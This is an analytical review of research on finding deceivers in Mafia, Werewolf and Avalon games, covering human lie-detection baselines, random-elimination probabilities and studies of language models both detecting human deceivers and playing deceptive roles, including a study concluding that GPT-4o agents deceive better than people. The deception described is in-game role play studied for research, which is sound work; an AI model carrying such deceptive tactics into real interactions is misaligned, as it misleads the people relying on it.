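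In each round the players elected a leader, who proposed a team for a mission. Everyone voted twice on both the leader and the team, once by raising a hand and once in secret on a computer. The chosen team then secretly voted for the mission to succeed or fail. Villagers won a round by keeping spies off the team, and spies won by making the mission fail. Players earned money for becoming leader and for winning the game.

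These recordings are unusual because players voted twice, once in public and once in secret, and could change their vote between the two. The facilitator announced any mismatch to the group. A mismatch shows that somebody misled the other players, which a role label alone can't show. That person was not necessarily a spy, because villagers could also hide their votes.

The corpus has supported several kinds of research. Spitzley and colleagues used transcripts of 47 games to relate speech to personality, with the player's role only as a control variable. According to Yang and colleagues, another group used 280 videos from an adapted Mafia game, 110 of spies and 170 of villagers, to study facial behaviour. The games give a weaker human baseline for role detection than they might seem to. Spitzley and colleagues report that an earlier Mafia study counted a win for the honest side as successful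 detection, but a team can win even if some of its members suspected the wrong people throughout.

### Multimodal models as viewers

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether general-purpose AI models can judge what people say in filmed games. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the One Night films from *Werewolf Among Us*. MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which can take images or sound as well as text.

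The researchers first noted by hand what each player did during the night. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then read the transcripts together with the roles, night actions and votes, and gave 2,360 utterances one of three labels. If K is what the speaker privately knows at that moment and φ is what the speaker claims, the statement is:

- true if K implies φ
- false if K implies that φ is not the case
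- neutral otherwise, which covers guesses, opinions and questions

A secret card swap therefore can't turn a sincere claim into a lie. People checked a fifth of the Ego4D labels and agreed with 96.6% of those they checked.

The labels can also be used to estimate how often people lie aloud. Among the Ego4D players, who were mostly novices, 18.9% of identity declarations were false, compared with 51.6% among the experienced players on YouTube. The YouTube figure depends heavily on the choice of utterances. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues labelled only 543 YouTube utterances instead of 1,541, and the figure was 28.6%.

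Each model received the rules, the conversation so far and one utterance, without anyone's role, and had to choose a label. The table gives results for six of the twelve models, first for novices and then for experienced players:

| Model | True and false statements labelled correctly | F1 for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% / 28.6% | 29.9% / 41.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4% / 34.0% | 9.1% / 34.9% |
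| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0% / 28.6% | 19.2% / 33.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.2% / 11.7% | 4.1% / 14.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.7% / 4.4% | 5.9% / 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5% / 45.2% | 0.0% / 16.2% |

Llama 3 labelled more of the novices' factual claims correctly than any other model, but caught none of their lies. Most factual claims are true, so a model that tends to answer "true" gets most of them right. F1 for false statements is a better measure of how well a model catches lies, and GPT-4o had the highest score in both sets. Calling every utterance in the novice games false would score at most about 10%, calculated from the published proportions of each label. GPT-4o scored well above that, but eight of the twelve models scored below 10%.

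Kang and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to cautious training, which leads models to answer "neutral", and partly to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend. Models may also choose "neutral" when unsure because it is the correct label for at least 76% of the novices' utterances. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, since always answering "neutral" would score at least 76% and the best model scored 76.4%.

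Despite the benchmark's name, its main comparison may largely be a test of reading. The scores it gives for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, are identical to the scores the paper reports for them with text alone. Separate experiments with GPT-4o mini show what pictures and sound added:

| Input to GPT-4o mini, novice games | True and false statements labelled correctly |
|---|---|
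| Text alone | 39.4% |
| Text and one video frame | 38.6% |
| Text and three frames | 35.4% |
| Text and an analysis of the speaker's face | 32.3% |
| Text and an analysis of the speaker's body | 37.8% |
| Text and an analysis of the speaker's voice | 36.2% |
| Text without the earlier conversation | 13.4% |

The percentages fit a set of 127 true or false statements. If so, the model got one fewer answer right when given a frame and nine fewer when given the analysis of the face. On the YouTube games in the earlier version, Kang and colleagues found a larger drop, from 37.4% with text alone to 29.3% with a frame. Pictures raised the model's average F1 across the three labels on the novice games from 44.5% to 47.0%, but didn't help it tell truth from lies. The earlier conversation mattered far more than any picture. The only addition that improved the model's score on true and false statements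 was a running record of what each player had claimed and seen, which raised it to 41.7%, or about three more correct answers.

These results give little evidence about how much a person gains from watching, because one frame, or even three, can hardly show a hesitation or an exchange of glances. The models are also much weaker than today's best, and the comparison includes no human judges.

*Beyond Survival* (2025) uses games from the televised series *Panda Kill*. Its multiple-choice questions test role inference, persuasion and decisions by comparing a model's answers with what human players did. This measures how closely the model follows human strategy, which is not always the same as correctly identifying the werewolves.

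### What a transcript can fairly be compared with

Language models receive the largest collection of spoken games only as text. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, recorded about 18,800 nine-player games on the Chinese platform Fanlang, containing about 6,000 hours of speech. They trained a speech recognition system on 127 hours of Werewolf talk, which cut its character error rate from 4.5% to 3.7%. Where players refer to each other by number, a single wrong character can still change who is being accused. Even an accurate transcript omits tone, pace and hesitation.

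Some of the models that Wu and colleagues tested received even less. A language model first summarized each speech in under 200 words, then converted the summary into a table of what the speaker had claimed about each player. A confident accusation and a mumbled one could produce the same entry.

The researchers compared the models with people on 300 games, asking whom a villager should vote for at the first vote of each day. The human villagers chose werewolves more accurately than any of the models, but they had heard the speeches that the models could only read. The humans may have reasoned better, picked up useful information from the voices, or both, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

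Filmed games lose still more in transcription. "If you swapped these two, he is not the werewolf" makes sense to people who can see the speaker pointing, but a reader has to guess who "he" is. In One Night, sound can be evidence too. Lai and colleagues' instructions to annotators include an example of a player who argues from having heard movement at one part of the table during the night. The other players may have heard it as well and can judge whether the claim is honest, but a reader has only the speaker's word for it.

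Players have other advantages over a reader besides voices and faces: they know their own role, may have learned something during the night, and can question a suspect. But a reader can go back over the whole conversation without having to answer accusations. Players' votes are therefore a sensible baseline for a model that might play the game, but a poor baseline for judging how well a model reasons from a transcript.

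A text-only model's ability to identify deceivers is fairly compared with that of people who read the same transcript and have no other information. Researchers could then play sound recordings of the same games to a second group and show films of them to a third. If viewers named the deceivers more accurately than readers, the difference would show how much useful information a text-only model lacks. If viewers did no better, the lack of voices and faces would be a poor explanation for a model doing worse than the readers.

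## How well people find the deceivers

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies of deception outside games, in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. People who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard the speakers or watched them with sound. Only those who watched silent video did clearly worse, so players of written Mafia may lose less than one might expect by not seeing one another.

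Accuracy was low in every medium. On average, people classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They called 56% of statements true, and so recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Researchers call this tendency to believe statements *truth bias*. Results varied little between studies, and the best of 292 groups of judges averaged 73%. Bond and DePaulo think the occasional high scores were most likely due to chance, because they came from small samples.

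Most of these experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, which suits judges with no bias towards either answer. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if almost nobody lied and about 48% if almost everybody did. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data, focusing on truth bias and the equal split.

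### Why a vote is a different task

Judges in these experiments assessed one statement at a time and could answer "true" every time, whereas a bystander in Mafia has to pick one name from several. Suppose an outsider reads a game with eight bystanders and two mafiosi and judges each player separately, with the average accuracy from the experiments. The outsider would suspect about one mafioso (2 × 0.47 = 0.94) and three bystanders (8 × 0.39 = 3.1). Only 23% of the suspects would be mafiosi, compared with 20% of all players.

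To vote, the reader must also decide which suspect is most suspicious. Truth bias does not affect this choice if it makes everyone look more honest by the same amount, because the order of suspicion stays the same.

Bond and DePaulo also measure accuracy as d′, the difference in apparent honesty between truths and lies, in standard deviations, and find an average of 0.24. At the first vote, two of the eight other players are mafiosi, so a bystander who guessed would name one 25% of the time. If the bystander's suspicions of mafiosi and of honest players were normally distributed, with averages 0.24 standard deviations apart, that would rise to about 33%. This is only an illustration, since the chat in a full game may reveal more than the single statements in the experiments, which typically lasted 52 seconds.

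Voters can also use evidence that the experiments left out. People who describe how they discovered a lie in everyday life seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually say the discovery took days or longer and involved physical evidence or a third party. Mafia players get some evidence of this kind, because the game reveals the role of each player who is voted out, and earlier votes show who helped eliminate a bystander.

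In games where people can see one another, an accused bystander may look less honest because they want to be believed as much as an accused mafioso does. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on silent video, whether or not they were lying. Judges believed 47% of them, compared with 54% of speakers without such a motive.

### A classifier that beat the players

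*Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (Ibraheem, Gates, DeNero and Griffiths, 2020) compares a classifier with people who played text-based Mafia. The mafiosi tried to win the bystanders' votes by speaking more. The classifier distinguished mafiosi from bystanders with 70.3% accuracy and outperformed the human players.

The published account is a one-page abstract that omits the players' score, how it was calculated, the number of games, and the proportion of mafiosi among the players the classifier judged. If 21% were mafiosi, as in Ibraheem and colleagues' 2022 dataset, calling everyone a bystander would score 79%. If the researchers used equal numbers of each role, guessing would score 50%, and 70.3% would be a much better result.

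The players' score is equally hard to interpret, because each player voted for one person instead of labelling everybody. At the first vote of a ten-player game, a bystander voting at random picks a mafioso 25% of the time. But a researcher could also treat each vote as labelling one player a mafioso and the other seven honest. A correct vote would then get seven of the eight labels right and a wrong vote five, so random voting would score 69% and perfect voting 88%. The classifier's lead over the players could be large or trivial, depending on which method the researchers used.

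The 2020 study and the 2022 dataset may share some or all of their games. Ibraheem and DeNero co-wrote both papers, and the 2022 paper acknowledges Gates and Griffiths for helping to develop the experiment. The sample chat in the 2022 paper dates from November 2018, early enough for the 2020 study to have used it. Neither paper mentions any overlap, but counting them as independent evidence would be unsafe.

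Ibraheem and colleagues recorded the votes in their 2022 dataset but did not report how often bystanders voted for a mafioso. That figure would be the most direct human baseline for role detection in these games, and researchers could calculate it from the records.

### What random elimination would achieve

The paper does report which side tended to win. Readers can judge from this how well the players found the mafia only if they know how often the honest side would win without any skill.

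In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed a game without special roles in which nobody gives anything away by their behaviour. They showed that the honest players, called bystanders, can do no better than eliminate players at random. To choose someone at random, all players announce a number at the same time, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players left determines who is eliminated. One random number is enough to make the result random, so the mafiosi can't control it. The bystanders all vote for the chosen player, and as long as they are the majority, the mafia's votes make no difference. A cleverer plan would not help, because the mafiosi could follow it exactly as bystanders would until they had a majority.

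Under these conditions, a small mafia can make the game even, because its size needs to grow only with the square root of the number of players. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) gives an exact formula, which shows that the game is roughly even with six or seven mafiosi among 100 players.

These results don't apply to games with a detective, who secretly learns one player's side each night. Braverman and colleagues found that with even one detective, the mafia must be a fixed share of all players for the game to be balanced. Brand (2026) derives the best strategy for a game with one mafioso and one detective in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*. In that strategy, the detective uses cryptography to direct the votes anonymously.

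Migdał's method adapts easily to the rules that Ibraheem and colleagues used. Let D(b, m) be the honest side's chance of winning at the start of a day with b bystanders and m mafiosi. The vote removes a mafioso with probability m/(b + m), and the mafia kills a bystander the following night if the game is still going:

D(b, m) = m/(b + m) × D(b − 1, m − 1) + b/(b + m) × D(b − 2, m)

D is 1 if no mafiosi remain and 0 if there are at least as many mafiosi as bystanders. A game with ten players and two mafiosi opens with a night, so the first day starts with seven bystanders and two mafiosi. The calculation works up from the smallest groups:

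| Bystanders, mafiosi | Calculation | Honest side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 4, 1 | 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.333 | 0.467 |
| 6, 1 | 1/7 + 6/7 × 0.467 | 0.543 |
| 3, 2 | 2/5 × 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 5, 2 | 2/7 × 0.467 + 5/7 × 0.133 | 0.229 |
| 7, 2 | 2/9 × 0.543 + 7/9 × 0.229 | 0.298 |

The honest side therefore wins 29.8% of ten-player games. With nine players and two mafiosi, the same calculation gives 15.6%. The difference is large because the honest side can survive two wrong votes with ten players but only one with nine.

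The rule for when the two sides are equal in number matters just as much. In Migdał's version, play continues at that point, and a tied vote eliminates one of the tied players at random. The honest side's chance of winning is still 29.8% with ten players but rises to 45.3% with nine, so adding a tenth player now lowers that chance. Win rates from two studies are hard to compare unless each is measured against random elimination under its own rules.

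### How the inexperienced players did

Ibraheem and colleagues report that the mafia was twice as likely to win as the bystanders, which would give the bystanders about 15 of the 44 games. The games had between four and ten players, but the published averages and standard deviations imply that at least 37 of them had ten. For the mixes of game sizes that fit those figures, the bystanders would win 27% to 28% of games, or about 12, with random elimination. The difference of three games is about one standard error, so the results don't clearly show that these groups did better than random elimination.

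It doesn't rule out some skill either, because a small advantage in voting has a large effect on who wins. The table shows what would happen in a ten-player game if each mafioso were more likely than each bystander to be voted out:

| Mafioso's chance of elimination relative to a bystander's | First vote removes a mafioso | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 22.2% | 29.8% |
| 1.1 times | 23.9% | 33.1% |
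| 1.5 times | 30.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 times | 36.4% | 56.2% |

An advantage of only 10% would produce the reported win rate. With 44 games, though, the honest side's true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%. A 22% chance would mean that voting did somewhat worse than a random draw, while a 49% chance would require a mafioso to be more than one and a half times as likely as a bystander to be voted out.

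Individual bystanders may also have voted better than the win rate suggests. Random elimination benefits from all the bystanders voting for the same name. Suppose three bystanders each vote for another player at random, while two mafiosi both vote for the same bystander. The group then eliminates a mafioso only 14% of the time, compared with 40% if the bystanders agree on a random name. If the mafiosi in the real games voted together, the bystanders needed some insight or coordination to match random elimination. Ibraheem and colleagues don't report how often the mafiosi voted together.

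The mafiosi were as inexperienced as the people looking for them, so these games set a low standard for a language model. A model that won 70% of ten-player games as one of two mafiosi would have done no better than mafiosi do when the group eliminates players at random.

### Whether experience helps

Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at spotting lies outside games. In 19 studies, Bond and DePaulo compared police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other presumed experts with non-experts who judged the same messages, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Researchers still dispute whether a few individuals have a real talent for it. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the psychologists O'Sullivan and Ekman found small groups who did very well with particular kinds of lies, such as police officers judging deceit about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree,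 based on a statistical method that corrects for the measurement errors of short tests.

Familiarity with the speaker helps a little. Judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. Migdał writes that, in his own experience of Mafia, strangers usually eliminate a random person, perhaps someone who is always nervous, while people who know each other very well can pick up faint signals. In Bond and DePaulo's review, however, even long-term acquaintances scored within a few points of 50%.

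Experience with Mafia itself could still matter, because regular players learn which claims to check and how to read a voting record. But deceivers learn too, so the win rate may stay the same even if everyone is playing better. To measure how practice affects role detection, researchers would have to test novices and regulars against the same deceivers.

### Private suspicion and the group's vote

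Bond and DePaulo's figures are for individual judges, whereas Mafia players discuss their suspicions before they vote. If seven bystanders each had a d′ of 0.24 and made independent errors, averaging their impressions through discussion would give the group a d′ of about 0.63. The player they suspected most would then be a mafioso about 44% of the time, twice the chance rate of 22%. But real bystanders have all read the same chat, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The mafiosi also take part in the discussion and can encourage those mistakes.

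Talking to a suspect may make people more trusting. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people judged 65% of statements true when they talked to the speaker and 56% when they watched the speaker talk to somebody else. Experiments that compared the two situations directly found no significant difference in accuracy.

Bystanders can judge well individually and still eliminate an honest player. Suppose three of seven bystanders vote for Ann, who is a mafioso, and two vote for Ben, who isn't. The other two each vote for a different honest player. If both mafiosi vote for Ben, he is eliminated by four votes to three. The bystanders cast 43% of their votes correctly, above the 25% expected by chance, but the elimination counts as a failure. Researchers who record only eliminations or wins would miss the bystanders' skill. Individual votes are a better measure, although a player may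 just be following the majority. Researchers would have to ask players privately, before and after the discussion, to find out whom each one suspects.

Players can also vote correctly without detecting deception. In the 2020 study, groups tended to eliminate talkative players, and the mafia talked more. A group that voted out whoever talked the most might therefore catch mafiosi more often than chance without recognising any lies. Researchers could check for this by comparing the accuracy of the players' votes with that of always voting for the most talkative player. If the simple rule did as well as the players, their score would be weak evidence that they could recognise deception.

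## Language models reading human games for the deceivers

Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, calculated how accurately the bystanders had voted in 15 of Ibraheem and colleagues' games and compared this with GPT-4's accuracy. They concluded that GPT-4 found deceivers more accurately than both trained classifiers and the players. The evidence that it beat the classifiers is reasonable, though it comes from few games. The evidence that it beat the players is much weaker, because guessing might explain most of GPT-4's score in that comparison.

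### GPT-4 and two classifiers

Yoo and Kim dropped six of the 44 games because the mafia had killed nobody in them, trained classifiers on 23 and tested on the other 15. They cut off each test game at the end of the second, third and fourth day, if it lasted that long, which produced 31 samples. They replaced the players' names with labels such as P3, which they reshuffled for every sample. The text showed who had died and who had voted for whom, but not the roles of the dead, because revealing a dead player as mafia would have given away one of the answers.

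GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo received the rules, the transcript, and an instruction to reason step by step and name two mafiosi, but no worked examples. Of the two classifiers, BERT-Multilabel read the transcript and picked two labels. BERT-Utterance, adapted from the utterance classification of Ibraheem and colleagues, scored each player separately and gave silent players a probability of zero. Each pair of figures in the table gives single-match accuracy, then exact-match accuracy.

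| Detector | Up to day 2 (15 samples) | Up to day 3 (12) | Up to day 4 (4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0% / 13.3% | 75.0% / 33.3% | 100% / 0% | 80.6% / 19.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.1% / 0% | 33.3% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 41.9% / 0% |
| BERT-Utterance | 61.3% / 16.0% | 55.0% / 6.7% | 40.0% / 0% | 56.1% / 10.3% |
| BERT-Multilabel | 33.3% / 0% | 58.3% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% | 45.2% / 0% |
| Random | 31.7% / 1.5% | 32.7% / 1.9% | 38.8% / 2.0% | 33.0% / 1.7% |

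The random row in the table is too low a baseline, because Yoo and Kim drew two names from twelve when the test games averaged 9.73 players. A reader can also rule out anyone the mafia killed at night. In a ten-player game with two players killed at night, guessing two of the remaining eight would find at least one mafioso 46.4% of the time and both 3.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore did no better than guessing.

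GPT-4 clearly did better. In the transcripts up to day 2, which include each game once, it named at least one mafioso in 12 of 15 games. A guesser with a 46.4% chance of success in each game would do that well about once in a hundred attempts. GPT-4 also had higher overall single-match accuracy than both classifiers, but they had only 23 games to learn from, and more data might have narrowed the gap. Its accuracy did not improve steadily as the transcripts got longer. Exact-match accuracy rose on day 3 and fell to zero on day 4, which had only four samples.

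### GPT-4 and the players' votes

To compare GPT-4 with people, Yoo and Kim asked it for a single name and told it to exclude players the group had already voted out. The human players' score is the share of bystanders' votes that went to a mafioso, ignoring abstentions. The last column of the table is a calculation for ten-player games in which every vote so far has removed a bystander.

| Game record | GPT-4 | Bystanders | Guessing |
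|---|---|---|---|
| Up to day 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Up to day 3 | 50.0% | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| Up to day 4 | 75.0% | 14.6% | Game already over |
| All | 45.2% | 30.7% | |

If no earlier vote has caught a mafioso, two of a bystander's six candidates are mafiosi at the second vote, and two of four at the third. GPT-4 has the same number of candidates, because the vote has just removed a player. If an earlier vote has caught a mafioso, the chance of guessing correctly halves. Yoo and Kim don't report how often that happened, so GPT-4's lead over guessing on day 3 could be between zero and about 25 percentage points.

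GPT-4 beat the players by about four and a half correct answers out of 31, and its whole lead came from days 3 and 4. The samples overlap, since a game cut off on day 4 contains the same game cut off on day 2. (The players' overall score is 28.8% in the paper's text, but the daily figures average 30.7%.) Yoo and Kim suggest that the mafiosi's lies misled the bystanders late in the game, while GPT-4 was outside the discussion and could read the whole text. They also warn that there are too few late samples for firm conclusions.

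GPT-4 and the players also had different information. GPT-4 read that day's votes and their result, which no player could see before voting. Players knew their own role and had heard the software announce the role of everyone they had voted out, but GPT-4 didn't have this information. The scoring may also have lowered GPT-4's results. When a vote removed a mafioso, the bystanders who had voted for that player were right, but GPT-4 had to name someone else. If that was the last mafioso, GPT-4 couldn't give a correct answer.

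### Votes, words and revealed roles

Even a good score wouldn't show that GPT-4 had recognised lies. In one example from Yoo and Kim, GPT-4 suspected two players because they had voted for the same victim on the first day and different ones on the second. In another, it named both mafiosi correctly but assumed, without a reason, that a player the group had voted out was a bystander.

Yoo and Kim tested how much the votes mattered by removing them. Up to day 2, GPT-4's single-match accuracy fell from 12 of 15 games to 7, which is what guessing would give. Up to day 3, it rose slightly from 9 of 12 games to 10, where guessing would give about 6. The conversation therefore seems to carry some information later in the game, but these few samples show none early on. Given only the votes, GPT-4 found a mafioso in 7 of 31 samples, fewer than random choice would. It may have suspected the players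 who attracted votes, who are usually bystanders.

The conversation can also reveal roles without anyone lying. Players who have just learned that they eliminated a mafioso may say so the next day, and removing the software's announcement leaves those remarks in the transcript. The length of a game is evidence too. In a ten-player game with a death every night, a fourth day can only happen if one of the first three votes removed a mafioso. A reader who knew this and named any two of the three players voted out would be right about at least one of them two times in three.

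Models can also react to features unrelated to players' roles. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had ten language models play a four-player Mafia in which a detective always knows who the mafioso is and a villager must decide whom to believe. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, and players called Bob did 2.2 points better than players called Diana. "Detection" in that study means believing a true accusation from an informed player, so its scores can't substitute for scores on human transcripts. But the biases are a good reason to shuffle names, as Yoo and Kim did.

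### Turning claims into constraints

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, used a language model only to read the game and left the deduction to an ordinary program. GPT-4.1 mini converted each round into constraints on the possible roles. Hard constraints, such as the fact that the mafia's victim is a bystander, eliminate every assignment of roles that breaks them. Soft constraints make an assignment more or less likely. A firm claim about roles, called an assertion, multiplies the score of every assignment that agrees with it by 10,000. Suspicions and votes, called hypotheses, have small weights, which the program adds together:

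score = 10,000^(assertions satisfied) × (1 + sum of the weights of hypotheses satisfied)

Dividing each score by the total gives a probability. The researchers set the weights by hand or by information gain, which is how much a hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the roles.

Suppose four people, two of whom are on the evil side, play a small version of Avalon. Ann and Ben go on a quest together and it fails, so at least one of them is evil. Cal then declares that Ann is evil, and Dee voices a mild suspicion of Ben, with a weight of 0.2.

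| Evil pair | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 10,000 × 1.2 = 12,000 | 37.5% |
| Ann and Cal | 10,000 | 31.2% |
| Ann and Dee | 10,000 | 31.2% |
| Ben and Cal | 1.2 | Under 0.01% |
| Ben and Dee | 1.2 | Under 0.01% |
| Cal and Dee | Eliminated by the failed quest | 0% |

Cal's claim has practically ruled out Ben and Cal as the evil pair, which is the case in which Cal is framing Ann. The formula gives an accusation the same weight whoever makes it. Xu and colleagues prove that their soft constraints come close to strict logic when all assertions are true, which a method for finding deceivers can hardly assume.

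In Mafia, the program used only night deaths, accusations and votes, not assertions. Xu and colleagues measured the average probability that each method gave to a player's true role in the 44 games of Ibraheem and colleagues. Using only the number of mafiosi would score 0.68. Adding night deaths raised this to 0.70, and adding accusations and votes raised it to 0.73. A language model working alone scored 0.56 with the whole conversation and 0.66 with the current round. These low scores may reflect poor handling of probabilities more than poor judgement, since giving every player a 50% chance of being a mafioso would score 0.50. Even from the mafia's point of view, with the answer available, the model scored only 0.59 with the whole conversation.

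The paper also reports the share of roles that were correct in the single most probable assignment. The program scored 0.90 with night deaths alone and 0.76 once it also had the accusations and votes. The 0.90 is unlikely to be a real result, because night deaths leave all the remaining assignments equally probable, and choosing among them at random would score about 0.70. The program works through assignments in the order of the game files, so the order of players in those files most likely favoured the right answer.

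The program scored 0.34 at identifying each player's exact role in 21 human Avalon games, where chance was 0.27. Five language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 0.14 and 0.16. On a separate collection of Avalon records without dialogue, the program scored 0.33 in games of the same size. The two collections contain different games, but the similar scores suggest that the program relied mostly on quests and votes. Xu and colleagues write that language models fall short of "human-level" role identification, although they did not measure how well people identify roles.

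### Training on machine-written games

A detector needs many labelled games to learn from, and human ones are scarce. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used language models to write all 5,000 utterances in 250 five-player Avalon games. A program first fixed the roles, votes and quest results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote each player's lines to fit an assigned skill level and tactic, such as half-truths or reverse accusations. The instructions describe the least skilled deceivers as prone to obvious giveaways, such as contradicting themselves.

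The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to imitate written analyses of these games, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right players. They tested it on 25 unseen generated games and 20 games played by people. The table shows how often each detector named both evil players and nobody else at the end of a game.

| Detector | Generated games | Human games |
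|---|---|---|
| Two names at random | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before training, two prompts | 24.0% and 48.0% | 40.0% and 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version on generated games | 72.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.0% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.0% | Not tested |

The four large models, all from 2026, scored far above chance, even after accounting for the information in the quest results. Across the whole corpus, a random choice among the pairs consistent with those results would be right about 32% of the time. But other language models wrote the lines in the 25 games as instructed, so the scores don't measure how well these models would find human deceivers. The best trained version of Qwen3-8B did only half as well on human games as on generated ones.

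Saad and colleagues emphasise that training improved F1 on human games in every version, from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60 across all rounds. Much of this gain came from naming more people. The model named 1.2 or 1.6 players a round before training and 2.1–3.1 afterwards. Accusing all five candidates every round would score 0.57, higher than about half of the trained versions. The prompt mattered at least as much as the training. A prompt that explained how to weigh the evidence and how many names to give raised one untrained model from one correct game in 20 to eight in 20.

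### Games the model may already have read

Ibraheem and colleagues published their games online, and Yoo and Kim do not report checking whether GPT-4 had seen them in training. Reshuffling the labels makes it harder to recall an answer by name, but the messages are unchanged. A model that had memorised them might still recognise who wrote each one. GPT-4 named both mafiosi in only six of 31 samples, which is evidence against wholesale recall, but partial recall would be harder to detect. The risk is greater for forum games such as those on Mafiascum, because the posts have been on the public web for years, often with discussion of the roles after the game.

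Researchers can look for contamination by giving a model the start of a game transcript and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A better safeguard is to test the model on new, unpublished games. If it does much worse on those than on old games with the same rules and similar players, its score on the old games probably depended on memory.

### A fair match with human voters

Unlike Yoo and Kim, Wu and colleagues found that people did better than the models, but the people had the advantage of hearing the speeches. To settle which is better, researchers would have to stop the transcript just before a vote and have the model vote in place of one bystander. The model would know that player's role and the announced roles of everyone already voted out, and would choose from the same candidates as the player. Researchers would then score both against the chance rate for that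 vote.

They would also need far more games than Yoo and Kim's 15. If people are right 31% of the time and a model 45%, a study with one human and one model judgement per game would need about 185 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Human players' choices can't serve as the answer key for identifying deceivers. Leading models of 2025 fell short on *Beyond Survival*, but a model could lose marks there for rightly suspecting a werewolf whom the human player trusted.

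Even if the model won a fair match, it might not have detected lies. One test would be to compare how often it caught mafiosi who made false claims about themselves with how often it caught those who said nothing false. If it caught both groups equally often, it was probably relying on votes, accusations or how much people talked.

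## Human and machine deceivers judged by the same detector

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used the same detector on games between people and games between language models. It identified the mafiosi less often in the model games, and they concluded that models deceive better than people. But chance could easily produce the difference they found, and a small change they made to the rules could account for most or all of it.

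### Ten copies of GPT-4o at one table

Kao and colleagues ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two were mafiosi and eight were bystanders. In many earlier experiments, models spoke in a fixed or random order, which is unlike a chatroom, where people interrupt or stay silent. Here each agent chose when to speak, using three prompts to the same model:

- The scheduler prompt gives the agent its name, its role, the rules, both sides' aims and the conversation so far. It then asks whether to send a message or wait.
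- The generator prompt follows if the agent decides to send a message, and asks for one from that player's point of view.
- The voting prompt asks whom to eliminate.

Mafiosi also saw everyone's role and the mafia's night conversation. The prompts did not encourage agents to talk or to stay quiet. An early voting prompt used the same wording for day and night, and a mafioso called Finley mistook the choice of a night victim for another daytime vote. The researchers then switched to "lynch" for the day and "kill" for the night.

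For comparison, they used 28 of the 44 human games from Ibraheem and colleagues, excluding the rest because players had not voted or had run into technical problems. They put both sets of transcripts into the same format and removed the roles of players the group had voted out.

The detector was GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model. It read each game up to the end of a given day and named two mafiosi. A game that lasted four days therefore produced four samples. The table gives the published percentages, with the number of correct answers that they imply:

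| Record up to | Single-match, model games | Single-match, human games | Exact-match, model games | Exact-match, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.43% (11 of 35) | 46.43% (13 of 28) | 0% (0 of 35) | 10.71% (3 of 28) |
| Day 2 | 51.43% (18 of 35) | 57.14% (16 of 28) | 8.57% (3 of 35) | 10.71% (3 of 28) |
| Day 3 | 68.75% (22 of 32) | 73.91% (17 of 23) | 12.50% (4 of 32) | 17.39% (4 of 23) |
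| Day 4 | 78.00% (7 of 9) | 62.50% (5 of 8) | 22.00% (2 of 9) | 12.50% (1 of 8) |
| All | 52.27% (58 of 111) | 58.62% (51 of 87) | 8.09% (9 of 111) | 12.64% (11 of 87) |

On day 4, the detector did better on the model games by both measures, so the result is not consistent across days, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. So few games lasted until day 4 that the reversal is weak evidence.

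The conclusion that models deceive better depends on four claims:

1. The better the mafiosi deceive, the less often a detector names them.
2. The two sets of games are alike except for who played them.
3. The detector reads both kinds of transcript equally well.
4. The detector was less accurate on the model games by more than chance would explain.

### What a wrong guess measures

Kao and colleagues treat everything a mafioso says as a lie because the role is deceptive. But the role alone doesn't show that a particular statement is a lie, and *WOLF* (2025), which tests models at Werewolf, criticises earlier game-based evaluations for not labelling which statements were lies. Detector accuracy can still indicate how well mafiosi hide their role, but it also depends on the bystanders, because a detector will struggle to tell the two apart if the bystanders look guilty.

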